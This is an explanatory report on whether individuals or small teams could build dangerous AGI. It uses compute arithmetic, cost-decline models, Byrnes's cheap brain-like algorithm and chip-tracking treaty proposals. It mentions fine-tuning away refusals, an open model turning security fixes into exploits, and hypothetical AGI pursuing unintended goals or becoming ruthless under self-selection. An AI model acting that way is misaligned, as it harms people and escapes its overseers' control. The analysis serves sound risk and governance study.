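# Whether individuals and small teams could build dangerous AGI from cheap compute and open models

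## The question and the three routes open to a small builder

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do, without human steering, nearly all the intellectual work people can do. The organisations closest to building one, the frontier labs, have hundreds or thousands of staff and billions of dollars. Most plans for making AGI safe focus on regulating those labs, inspecting their data centres or persuading them to agree on limits. These plans assume that nobody much smaller could build AGI. The question is whether an individual or a small team could build a dangerous AGI with rented chips and freely available models. An AGI is dangerous in this sense if its builder directs it to cause very large harm, or if it pursues goals its builder never intended.

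People who write about AI risk have long worried that individuals or small teams could build dangerous AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons for expecting AGI to kill everyone, includes a version of this worry as its fourth item. Graphics processors are everywhere and published algorithms keep improving, so weaker and weaker actors become able to build AGI. Yudkowsky argues that if all the powerful actors held back together, they would only delay the deadline, unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide. He concludes that the first careful group with an AGI would have to use it to stop everyone else. The strength of this argument depends on how weak the other actors can be. He guesses that five others would have the capability two years after the leader, and five more large companies would be a very different problem from fifty thousand hobbyists.

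In *AGI in a vulnerable world*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Asya Bergal considers a world where a very large number of people, including hobbyists, can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build safe AGI. Bergal thinks this is more likely if safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI, if progress depends more on software than on computing power, if the computing power available to individuals grows quickly, and if organisations are bad at keeping their software secret.

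The answer matters for policy because most current regulation rests on assumptions that Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, calls "Big Compute": capable models need enormous computing clusters, clusters are easy to see, and few people own them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, base a draft treaty on tracking AI chips. They concede that if the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, ordinary consumer computers will eventually become dangerous, and it is unclear whether anyone could monitor those. Their treaty would therefore restrict some AI research as well as chips.

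### Models, training and agents

A modern AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. To train it, the developer starts with random values, feeds in a piece of text, measures how badly the model predicts what comes next, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. This is repeated over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, this first and most computationally intensive stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the finished model, called inference, takes a tiny fraction of that computation each time.

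Most leading companies keep their models' parameters on their own servers and sell access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, so anyone can download, run and alter them, and nobody can recall them afterwards. But the developer often keeps the training data and code private, so someone with the parameters may be able to change the model but not repeat the training that produced it.

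The usual way to change a model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. This can add a specialist skill, such as reading X-rays, or remove the refusals the original developer trained into it. One cheap form of fine-tuning is distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Because distillation needs a stronger model to copy, it spreads existing capabilities but cannot directly exceed those of the best existing system.

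A model by itself only turns inputs into outputs. To make it pursue a task, a programmer wraps it in a scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives it a memory, tools such as a web browser, and a loop in which it selects an action, receives the result and selects again. The model and scaffold together are called an agent. Writing a basic scaffold takes ordinary programming skill and no training compute.

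### Counting compute

People measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The sum is simple:

total FLOP = number of chips × effective FLOP per second per chip × seconds

A chip's effective speed is below its theoretical peak because it spends much of its time waiting for memory or for other chips. Nvidia's H100, a common reference point for AI chips, has a theoretical peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second in a standard training format. *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, puts typical utilisation in large runs at 30 to 50% of peak, and Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) recommended assuming 30% for language models. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a little above that 30%, at 380 to 430 trillion FLOP per second per chip on up to 16,000 H100s. So 4×10¹⁴ effective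 FLOP per second is a reasonable round figure for one H100.

A modest training run provides a useful check on the round figure. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, trained a model from scratch in about 15,632 chip-hours, or five days on 128 H100s. Each chip ran at 558 trillion FLOP per second, for a total of about 3×10²² FLOP. The round figure gives 2×10²², which is close enough for any purpose here.

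The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. At 4×10¹⁴ FLOP per second, one H100 would need nearly 8,000 years to do that much computation, and 16,000 of them would need about six months.

Training compute can also be estimated without knowing the hardware. Each parameter requires about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) for every token, or word fragment, that passes through the model. Calculating how to adjust the parameter requires about four more, so training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model with five passes over 1,000 examples of 10,000 tokens each therefore takes about 10¹⁹ FLOP, or roughly seven H100-hours. The largest training runs use about ten million times as much compute.

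### How small is small?

"Small builder" covers a wide range, and an argument that holds at one end can fail at the other. Suppose, for round numbers, that an H100 rents for $2 an hour and the builder spends the whole budget on a single run.

| Builder | Budget | H100-hours | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | $10,000 | 5,000 | 7×10²¹ |
| Small group | $1 million | 500,000 | 7×10²³ |
| Small company, up to 30 people | $20 million | 10 million | 1.4×10²⁵ |

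The individual gets slightly less than the 8×10²¹ FLOP that Epoch AI calculates for a large image model OpenAI trained in 2020. The small group gets under a fifth of the roughly 4×10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues list for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025. The small company gets more than three times DeepSeek-R1's total, but only a seventh of 10²⁶ FLOP.

These are upper limits, because real projects pay salaries, buy data and run many experiments that fail. Paying thirty good engineers could use up a large part of $20 million in a year or two.

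There is little agreement about how large a training run must be before it becomes dangerous. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international AI agreements, four of which would prohibit training runs above a set size. One sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷, a thousandfold range. On paper, the small company could exceed the two lowest limits but would remain far below the others. The small group would exceed none of them, although the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would require approval for its run, since they want to monitor everything above 10²² FLOP. The individual would not need permission under any of the four proposals. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training produces particularly dangerous capabilities, and they set their own limit low for that reason.

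### Three routes

One route is to adapt a released model. The builder downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it and builds a scaffold around it. This can take very little compute, as the seven-hour example suggests, but running a very large model, or thousands of copies of a small one, still takes substantial hardware. The builder needs to be a competent programmer, with some machine-learning experience for the fine-tuning. Luck depends almost entirely on what other people choose to release.

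This route has clearly been getting stronger. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) describes how agent scaffolds and compression have brought abilities once confined to frontier systems to models that need little compute, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open models an average of four months behind the best closed ones in May 2026. It is less clear how much this route helps a small builder reach AGI. Scott Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) argues that people with open weights can use a model "but not improve upon it", whereas a frontier lab can go on to build the next one. That seems a bit too strong, since fine-tuning and scaffolding do improve models at particular tasks, but it is an open question whether they can turn a model that falls short of AGI into AGI. If they can't, this route leads to AGI only when somebody releases a model that is already AGI or very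 close to it, in which case the small builder has contributed little.

An AI system can do damage long before it is general. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on versions that had not yet received them, at roughly $1,000 per attack. This suggests that released models can cause harm, but it isn't evidence that anyone can build AGI from one.

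One route is to train a competitive model from scratch, as a frontier lab does, but with less money. Compute is the obvious obstacle. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 to buy in 2025, by the estimate of Scher and colleagues, and would need almost 500 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. The builder also needs skill. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) treats compute as the main determinant of capability, but adds that training at large scale is a hard engineering problem and that owning the chips does not guarantee a powerful model. Luck matters less on this route than on the other two, because results improve fairly predictably with scale.

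**Discovering a much cheaper method.** If current methods are very wasteful, the calculations above stop mattering. Steven Byrnes (2025) makes the boldest version of this argument in *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects that today's language models will never reach AGI, and that some undiscovered, more brain-like learning algorithm will. He thinks it could be trained from scratch on something like one consumer gaming GPU. He guesses that going from the first version that looks at all impressive to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. After that, he thinks, tens of thousands of actors around the world could train a superintelligence.

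Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain, which lets people run companies and invent sciences, and whose design is compact enough to fit in the genome. The brain shows that a suitable learning algorithm exists, but it is much weaker evidence that a small team will find it. Byrnes says that researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out the brain's algorithm without success. The efficiency gain would also be far larger than the field's famous ones. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, while Byrnes expects AGI to need a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022. This route therefore requires hardly any compute, but it requires a rare kind of research insight instead of engineering experience, and a great deal of luck.

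The routes can feed one another. A released model might help an amateur debug a training run, and a published discovery would make training from scratch cheap for everybody. But evidence about one route is often weak evidence about the others. Falling chip prices are directly relevant to training from scratch but hardly relevant to whether an unknown algorithm exists, and Byrnes calls the curves relating compute to performance "just irrelevant" to his scenario. A hobbyist's agent that gets stuck in a loop is evidence about one model in one scaffold, and next year's release may behave quite differently. Small teams have invented important techniques, but this does not show that they could have afforded to train the systems that later used them.

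### Building first and building later

"Could a small team build AGI?" can mean building it before the frontier labs do or some years after them. People who disagree about the answer are often answering different versions of the question.

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of better chips and algorithms. The access effect is that any given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that any given budget buys more performance, which benefits the biggest spenders too. Small builders therefore keep reaching levels of performance that large developers have already passed. On this model, dangerous capabilities appear first in a large developer's system and spread afterwards. Oliver Sourbut, in *Is the cat out of the bag?*, ranks the theft, leak or deliberate release of trained models and training algorithms as the largest channel for this spread,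 followed by distillation and then cheaper compute.

The model allows for exceptions where performance has a ceiling, as in reading handwritten digits, because the leaders can't improve further and others catch up. It also assumes that everyone has equal access to improvements in efficiency. Pilz and colleagues relax that assumption in the labs' favour, since labs employ many talented researchers and can keep their advances private, but an outsider who found Byrnes's algorithm and told nobody would have the advantage instead. Discovery is therefore the most likely way for a small builder to come first. Training from scratch could achieve this only if the frontier labs stopped or slowed down, which is roughly the situation a treaty would create. Adapting a released model nearly always means coming later, because somebody else had to train it.

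In Bergal's second scenario, someone builds safe AGI first, but it cannot protect the world against unsafe AGI built soon afterwards. Alexander is more hopeful. He puts the closed models' lead at about six months, and thinks that if those models were aligned (reliably acting as their developers intend), they could use the time to warn people and prepare defences. Pilz and colleagues also see some value in using the leading models defensively, for instance to find software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them, but they warn that in fields such as biotechnology the attacker may keep the advantage even against a better model. If so, a head start of any length might not be enough.

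## Arguments that anyone could eventually build AGI, and the replies

### Ever weaker builders

Yudkowsky made a version of this argument fourteen years before *AGI Ruin*, in a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He argued that computing power can substitute for understanding. Faster computers make it easier to build an AI by brute force, using methods the builder only half understands, but he saw no way they make it easier to build a safe one. He joked that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months.

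The same chapter sorts safety strategies by how many people have to cooperate. Yudkowsky thought a strategy could work if it needed one capable group, and sometimes if it needed a majority. He called a strategy unworkable if a single defector could wreck it. If hobbyists can build AGI, a single defector could wreck any agreement to hold off.

Bergal raised a similar worry in 2020, extrapolating from trends in machine learning. Large organisations made most of the progress at the frontier, but smaller teams were close behind and reproduced impressive results with far fewer resources. Bergal also doubted that the large organisations could stop a determined, well-funded thief from stealing their software. Bergal expected them to keep publishing, partly because secrecy makes recruiting harder. The leading labs have since become much more secretive. Other developers are still close behind, but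 many of them aren't small, and DeepSeek-R1 cost well over $1 million to develop.

The title of Bergal's post alludes to Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far nobody has drawn a black ball, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes", a scenario in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, metal and a battery. Cities would probably not have survived that. Nuclear weapons actually need plutonium or enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but nobody knew in advance that this would be so. Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop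 individuals from doing terrible things, no body can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would choose destruction.

AGI is a black ball of this kind only if it is cheap, very destructive, and hard to defend against. The need for compute limits who can build AGI, as the need for plutonium limits who can build a nuclear weapon. This is why the chip treaties matter so much, and an argument that AGI needs hardly any compute would undermine them.

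Nielsen (2025) argues that the basic danger of superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) is that it gives people power and makes dangerous technologies easier to create. He thinks many people wrongly dismiss the whole risk because they find a rogue AI implausible. If he is right, making AGI perfectly obedient would not help much with this problem, since it would also obey the few people who want to do harm.

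### The arithmetic of many builders

Yudkowsky's contrast between five other builders and a much larger number has some simple mathematics behind it. Suppose each of N builders has the same probability p of causing a catastrophe, and that one builder's luck has no bearing on another's. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 0.1%, the total risk is about 0.5% for five builders and about 99.995% for ten thousand. It passes 50% at 693 builders. Keeping it below 50% with ten thousand builders would require p to be below 0.007% for each.

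This result depends heavily on the independence assumption. Builders who all use the same published algorithm will share most of its flaws. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the algorithm is harmless, and a 10% chance that it gives each builder a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The average p is still 0.1%, and five builders still produce a risk of about 0.5%. But ten thousand builders now produce a risk of 10%, because a harmless algorithm stays harmless however many people use it.

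Builders also act at different times, so a small accident might lead governments to restrict later ones, and a careful early builder might set up defences that lower p for everyone who follows. The 99.995% therefore shouldn't be taken as a forecast. The argument about deliberate harm withstands these objections better than the one about accidents, because it depends on the worst few people in a large population, and a larger population is more likely to include some very bad people.

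### Is the know-how already widespread?

All of this assumes that thousands of people could build AGI. Sourbut thinks that knowledge is a weaker barrier than it looks, because although nobody has a finished recipe, the range of plausible designs has narrowed so much that a competent computer scientist who follows the field could list most of them. For example, the candidate methods for continual learning, the ability to go on learning while in use, include summarising old context, giving the model a searchable memory it can write to, and periodically training the model on its own history. Sourbut recalls having a good sense of a plausible path to general autonomous AI by 2021, and thinks that most capable engineers behind the frontier lack only the money for compute and the wish to build it.

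The recollection is weak evidence, since people tend to remember the guesses that turned out right. More importantly, writing down ten candidate designs is easy compared with finding out which of them work. Sourbut concedes much of this, acknowledging that a design space is not a finished design and that the people refining it are well funded. The remaining claim is that once one group has succeeded, others who already know the candidates can reproduce the result fairly quickly if they can afford the compute.

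Sourbut also argues that, even if nobody has a clever insight, somebody could imitate evolution in a large simulated environment with quite simple code, and a few more decades of growth in computing might be enough. That timeline looks optimistic. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines put the computation needed to replay evolution at around 10⁴¹ FLOP, which is 10¹⁵ times the largest training runs of 2025. Closing that gap would take fifty doublings, or a century if the price of compute halves every two years. Shortcuts might save most of that computation, but finding them would take the kind of insight that this approach was meant to avoid needing.

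### Byrnes's cheap algorithm

Byrnes's argument relies entirely on insight. In a footnote to *Foom & Doom 1*, he says that researchers training his brain-like method would more likely use ten H100s than a single gaming GPU, and he expects a training run to take a couple of weeks. Ten H100s running for two weeks perform about 5×10²¹ FLOP and cost about $6,700 to rent at $2 an hour each. An individual with $10,000 could afford one such run.

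Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years covers only the research that comes after the first impressive version, and he thinks getting to that version takes most of the work. He guessed in 2025 that the new method was probably 5 to 25 years away. A small team starting today would therefore face the long, uncertain part of the project first.

Byrnes expects the last stretch to be short because the two kinds of AI learn differently. Language models become useful early because they imitate an enormous amount of human writing, but going beyond what people already know is then harder. A brain-like system would start from nothing. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Getting such a system to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but the same process then carries it well past that level with little further research.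 In his view, the method looks useless for years, hardly anybody pays attention, and then it goes from irrelevant to superintelligent in at most about two years. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, crossing the same gap takes millions of person-years.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed the AlphaZero comparison in a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*. He estimated from AlphaZero's training curve that going from the level of a skilled human player to a strongly superhuman one would take roughly 30 to 300 times more compute. If a $6,700 run reached skilled human level, a run that reached the superhuman level would cost between $200,000 and $2 million. An individual couldn't afford that, but a small company easily could, so Greenblatt's correction matters more for how fast the change would come than for who could take part.

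### What the brain does and doesn't show

Joe Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) is the usual starting point for judging whether a few thousand dollars' worth of computation is close to what a brain does. In one method, he estimates computation from the number of signals in the brain. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (connections between neurons), and each receives a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second. If imitating the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith combined this with other methods and concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹.

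To turn this into a training cost, multiply by the length of a childhood and early career. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, so the central estimate gives

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

An H100 at 4×10¹⁴ effective FLOP per second would take about 694,000 hours to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. Other values in Carlsmith's range give very different answers.

| Brain's speed (FLOP per second) | Total over 10⁹ seconds | H100-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
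|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 6,900 | $14,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 694,000 | $1.4 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 69 million | $140 million |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 694 billion | $1.4 trillion |

The range of estimates is too wide to tell who could afford to train a brain-like AGI. At the low end, a determined individual could nearly afford one run. At the central estimate, a run is slightly too expensive for a small group but easily affordable for a small company. At 10¹⁷ it costs seven times the small company's budget, and at 10²¹ no organisation could pay for it. A commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* used a figure between the first two rows, 3×10²³ FLOP, and put the cost at about $200,000 in 2025 and $30,000 five years later. At $2 an hour it would cost about $420,000, so the prices are also uncertain by a factor of two.

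Byrnes's 5×10²¹ FLOP is half of the table's lowest total. He partly explains this by saying that an AI could learn a hundred times faster than a person, through faster processing, parallel experience and avoiding human inefficiencies. But neither faster processing nor splitting the same work across more chips reduces the number of operations. Only avoiding the inefficiencies can do that, so they would have to be very large, or the brain would have to be doing less useful computation than most of Carlsmith's range implies.

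FLOP may also be the wrong thing to count. Another commenter argued that the brain's advantage lies in moving information between its parts, and that one or two GPUs couldn't come close to matching it. The commenter put the number needed at 5,000 GPUs, but that figure came from a chatbot and the commenter hadn't checked it, so it deserves little weight. The objection is still reasonable, because AI chips already spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

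Hardware that can perform as many operations as a brain still needs software that performs the right ones. Carlsmith attached this condition to his own estimate, saying that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough given the right software, which may be very hard to create. The largest training runs of 2025 used about a hundred times the central lifetime figure and did not produce AGI. The 10⁹ seconds in that figure also exclude the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that selected the structure a newborn brain starts with.

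Byrnes acknowledges that little is known about the software. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with around six layers, and dozens of published theories about what the layers do contradict one another. He argues that if any theory were correct and complete, someone could turn it into a program that did what the cortex does, but that the existing programs are toys. He takes this as a sign that a major discovery has yet to be made. Some of his readers think it has mostly been made already. One pointed out that several different designs for language models perform about as well as the transformer and none does much better, which suggests that scale matters more than the choice of algorithm. Another replied that all of these designs might share the same limitation, which would also fit the evidence.

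### Would the well funded get there first?

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that before anyone has an AI that works extremely well, somebody will usually have one that works slightly worse. If that AI is valuable, many well-funded people will already be trying to improve it. To make a secret breakthrough, a small team would have to find something all of them had missed.

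Byrnes accepts that sudden breakthroughs of great commercial value are rare. His counterexamples in *Foom & Doom 1* are wheels on suitcases, the "torpedo" baseball bat, the original Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. These support his argument only weakly, because nobody was spending billions of dollars a year on luggage design, and nuclear chain reactions followed closely on the physics that made them conceivable. His better reply is that nobody has found the brain's algorithm so far, despite the money spent.

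Greenblatt argues that even if the algorithm exists, the first version to work would probably work only at enormous scale, because early versions of a new method are usually inefficient. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, somebody with a much bigger cluster will have trained a system that can automate large parts of AI research. Suppose the first working version needs a thousand times as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime, which is the sort of starting point he has in mind. On the central estimate of lifetime computation, that is 10²⁷ FLOP, or about $1.4 billion at rental prices, which only a frontier lab or a state could pay.

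Another commenter argued that evolution works by small steps, each of which has to be useful, so the brain's algorithm is probably a collection of many separate improvements. Researchers who found a few of them would already have something valuable, and larger organisations would notice. Byrnes answered that a partly complete brain-like system may still be worse than a language model at everything people care about, and so attract little attention. A third commenter observed that a steam engine copied piece by piece may do nothing until the last piece goes in.

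Byrnes also expects researchers to make the method efficient early, while it is still obscure, because nobody wants to wait a year for an experiment that could take two weeks. In July 2026 he added that the long series of efficiency gains in language models, so far as it is real, comes from their dependence on data and compute, and that a brain-like method wouldn't need a similar series. This is possible, but the conditions are demanding. The method has to stay unimpressive to everyone with a large cluster until it is nearly complete and needs little enough compute for everyone else to run it. If a lab tries the idea at scale before then, the lab will build AGI before individuals or small teams do.

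### Would language models get there first?

Byrnes's scenario also depends on language models not reaching AGI before someone discovers the algorithm he expects. If they do, the labs that can train the largest models will have AGI first. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he rules this out without much argument and says the world will soon find out whether he is right.

Byrnes gave more of his reasoning in an interview in early 2026. He used to say that language models would plateau, but he now thinks "plateau" was never the right word, since chess programs keep getting better at chess too. He expects that language models will never match people's ability to keep building new ideas on top of other new ideas. A model's parameters hold what it learned in training, while anything it works out later has to fit in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. Byrnes imagines sealing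 millions of models in a box for thousands of years with no new data. Humans in roughly that position invented language, mathematics and industry, and he doesn't think the models would.

As a simple fix, the interviewer suggested letting the system take notes on its work and retrain every few days. Byrnes replied that the model would get steadily worse unless something selected which new ideas to keep based on their results. With such selection, he thinks the model could keep improving, but would become more ruthless the longer the process ran, because it would be learning whatever achieves its objective.

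The sealed box is a much harder test than AGI has to pass. Most human intellectual work takes days or months and builds on existing writing. Byrnes could be right about the thousand years and still be wrong about who gets to AGI first. He admitted in the interview that the models' progress would have surprised him if he had been forced to guess beforehand. He also leaned towards thinking that models with this weakness couldn't take over the world, but had no firm opinion.

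### The Riemann hypothesis, and who makes discoveries now

One of Byrnes's examples now appears to support the other side of the argument. *Foom & Doom 1* answered the objection that somebody would already have found a much better algorithm by pointing to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. Nobody had proved it despite a million-dollar prize, and Byrnes's explanation was that it must be hard. He added that billions of dollars might not have been enough to solve it, and that the proof might still turn out to be elegant in hindsight.

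On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that he released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that the steps were valid.

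Byrnes's narrow point still holds, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis existed and many clever people wanted it, yet nobody found it for 167 years. The forecasts also support him. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that a week before the announcement, forecasters still put the date at 2035. Experts were badly wrong about how close this discovery was, and they could be equally wrong about a learning algorithm.

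It is still unclear whether his suggestion about elegance is right. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the written version of the proof runs to about 60,000 pages, although Alpöge expects others to simplify it greatly.

Alpöge's proof came from a frontier lab, which weakens the small-builder argument. He works there and used the lab's AI, which he says "far outpaced" him towards the end. Two months earlier, OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the million-dollar prize problems, with an unreleased model that at one point ran 10,000 sub-agents on different parts of the work, according to Fortune (2026). The closest to a lone discoverer is Alessandro Masullo, who had been working on his own proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI. EconoTimes' *Stanford Professor Releases Draft Claiming General Riemann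 Hypothesis Proof* (2026) reports that he had worked on it for twelve years. His draft of more than 900 pages came out the same day as Alpöge's, and he says it is far from ready.

This bears on an objection Byrnes considered in 2025, that AI systems would discover the new paradigm before people did. He expected language models to help researchers in the way that search engines and programming libraries do. That comparison now looks wrong for mathematics, but it may still hold elsewhere. Williams raises the possibility that the ability to solve such problems doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding. The proof also doesn't clearly refute what Byrnes said in the interview. He allowed that language models might come up with a major new mathematical concept from existing knowledge, and doubted only that they could keep building on it for months. According to Alpöge, the proof descends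 from a known argument, and the work on it took about six weeks.

Mathematics also has an unusual advantage, because an AI can use a proof checker to learn with near certainty whether it has succeeded. Nobody has a similar way to check whether an algorithm will become AGI. But Yudkowsky, in the reaction that Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods to carry over to anything that can be definitely tested, including making AI better at making AI. In that case, Byrnes's own numbers imply that a large lab would have an advantage over a small builder. If a full training run takes ten H100s and two weeks, a cluster of 16,000 H100s could test 1,600 candidate algorithms at a time, with AI systems proposing them and reading the results. A small group with $1 million could pay for about 150 such runs in total. The cheaper the method, the more easily a lab can search for it automatically, though a lab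 committed to language models might not bother to look.

Byrnes also replied that he wasn't sure he cared whether a person or an AI found the method first, because once people know it, tens of thousands of them can use it. A lab that discovered it would have strong reasons to keep it secret, but doing so would be difficult. A frontier model's parameters take up a lot of storage and require expensive hardware to run, whereas a learning algorithm as simple as the one Byrnes has in mind might fit in a few pages, which an employee could memorize.

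## Models of how fast the cost of a given capability falls

A capability that only a frontier lab can afford to train this year will cost less to train next year. How fast the cost falls determines when small builders can train it themselves.

Pilz and colleagues break the conversion of money into performance into two steps. Chips turn dollars into operations, and algorithms turn operations into performance. If i is the investment, f_h gives the operations it buys and f_a gives the performance they yield, then

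performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time. Any improvement in either one makes a given level of performance cheaper (the access effect) and increases the performance available for a given budget (the performance effect).

Two historical examples suggest that the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of three to four each year. Training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a 3.8-fold fall each year. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on compute for its language model GPT-3 in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price, a fall of about 3.2-fold each year.

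### A worked example

Suppose a dangerous capability costs $100 million to train when it first appears, and the cost falls threefold a year. The time until a builder can afford it is

years = ln(starting cost ÷ budget) ÷ ln(3)

| Builder | Budget | Years until affordable | Effective compute $100 million then buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small company | $20 million | 1.5 | 5 times the original |
| Small group | $1 million | 4.2 | 100 times |
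| Individual | $10,000 | 8.4 | 10,000 times |

Effective compute is compute adjusted for better algorithms, so the last column shows the performance effect. By the time an individual can train the capability, a lab that never raised its budget has 10,000 times the effective compute it started with.

Labs do raise their budgets. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Publications* listed estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These estimates cover all of the companies' compute spending, not just their largest training runs. Growth this fast can't last until the individual in the example catches up, because a lab that tripled a $100 million budget every year would by then be spending $1 trillion.

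Each tenfold increase in the starting cost adds 2.1 years, so a capability that first cost $10 billion would take 8.4 years to reach the small group and 12.6 years to reach the individual.

### Rising costs at the frontier, falling costs behind it

Scharre's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, projects how fast the cost of a given capability will fall. Scharre assumed that chips' performance per dollar doubles every 2.1 years and that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8.4 months. Together, these rates would cut the cost by a factor of about 3.7 each year. Meanwhile, the cost of the largest training runs was doubling every ten months, but he expected that growth to slow as the cost approached the limit of what private companies can spend.

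| Frontier model of | Cost at the time | Cost to match it later |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $50 million | $4 million in 2024, $250,000 in 2026 |
| 2026 | $1.5 billion | $30 million in 2029, $2 million in 2031 |
| 2028 | $10 billion | $160 million in 2031, $10 million in 2033 |

On these assumptions, a handful of companies dominate the frontier, while less advanced capabilities spread quickly. At the same rate, an individual with $10,000 could match the 2026 frontier in about 2035.

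The 2022 model is GPT-4, and the $250,000 figure looks a little low. Scharre's figures imply that GPT-4 took about 2×10²⁵ FLOP to train. Four years of algorithmic progress at his rate would cut that to 4×10²³ FLOP, which would cost about $530,000 at $2 per H100-hour. A small group could still afford that, but it would cover only a final run that worked the first time. Scharre estimates that the final run for a frontier model cost tens of millions of dollars, and that earlier runs and experiments brought the total to around $100 million.

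Most of the projected fall in cost comes from better algorithms. Better chips alone make training only 1.4 times cheaper each year, and at that rate the $100 million capability would take 14 years to reach $1 million and 28 to reach $10,000. Secrecy therefore matters a great deal, because chip makers sell their improvements to anyone who can pay, but a lab can keep a better training method to itself. Pilz and colleagues observe that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost nothing comparable for GPT-4 in 2023, and that new methods now spread mainly when employees change companies. Scharre allows that secrecy could slow the fall, but he notes that open-source developers can improve algorithms using smaller models, and that information leaks. It is also unclear whether methods that save compute in a huge run save as much in a small one.

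Some estimates are much higher than Scharre's. A LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests that efficiency improves sixtyfold a year for developers reproducing what others have done. At that rate, the cost of the $100 million capability would fall to $1 million in just over a year. A commenter thought it plausible that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 16 to 26 a year, but thought those figures overstated algorithmic progress. The rate for small builders could therefore be well above or well below threefold a year, depending on how much they can copy.

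### The cost of running a model

The fastest declines reported recently are in the cost of using AI. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

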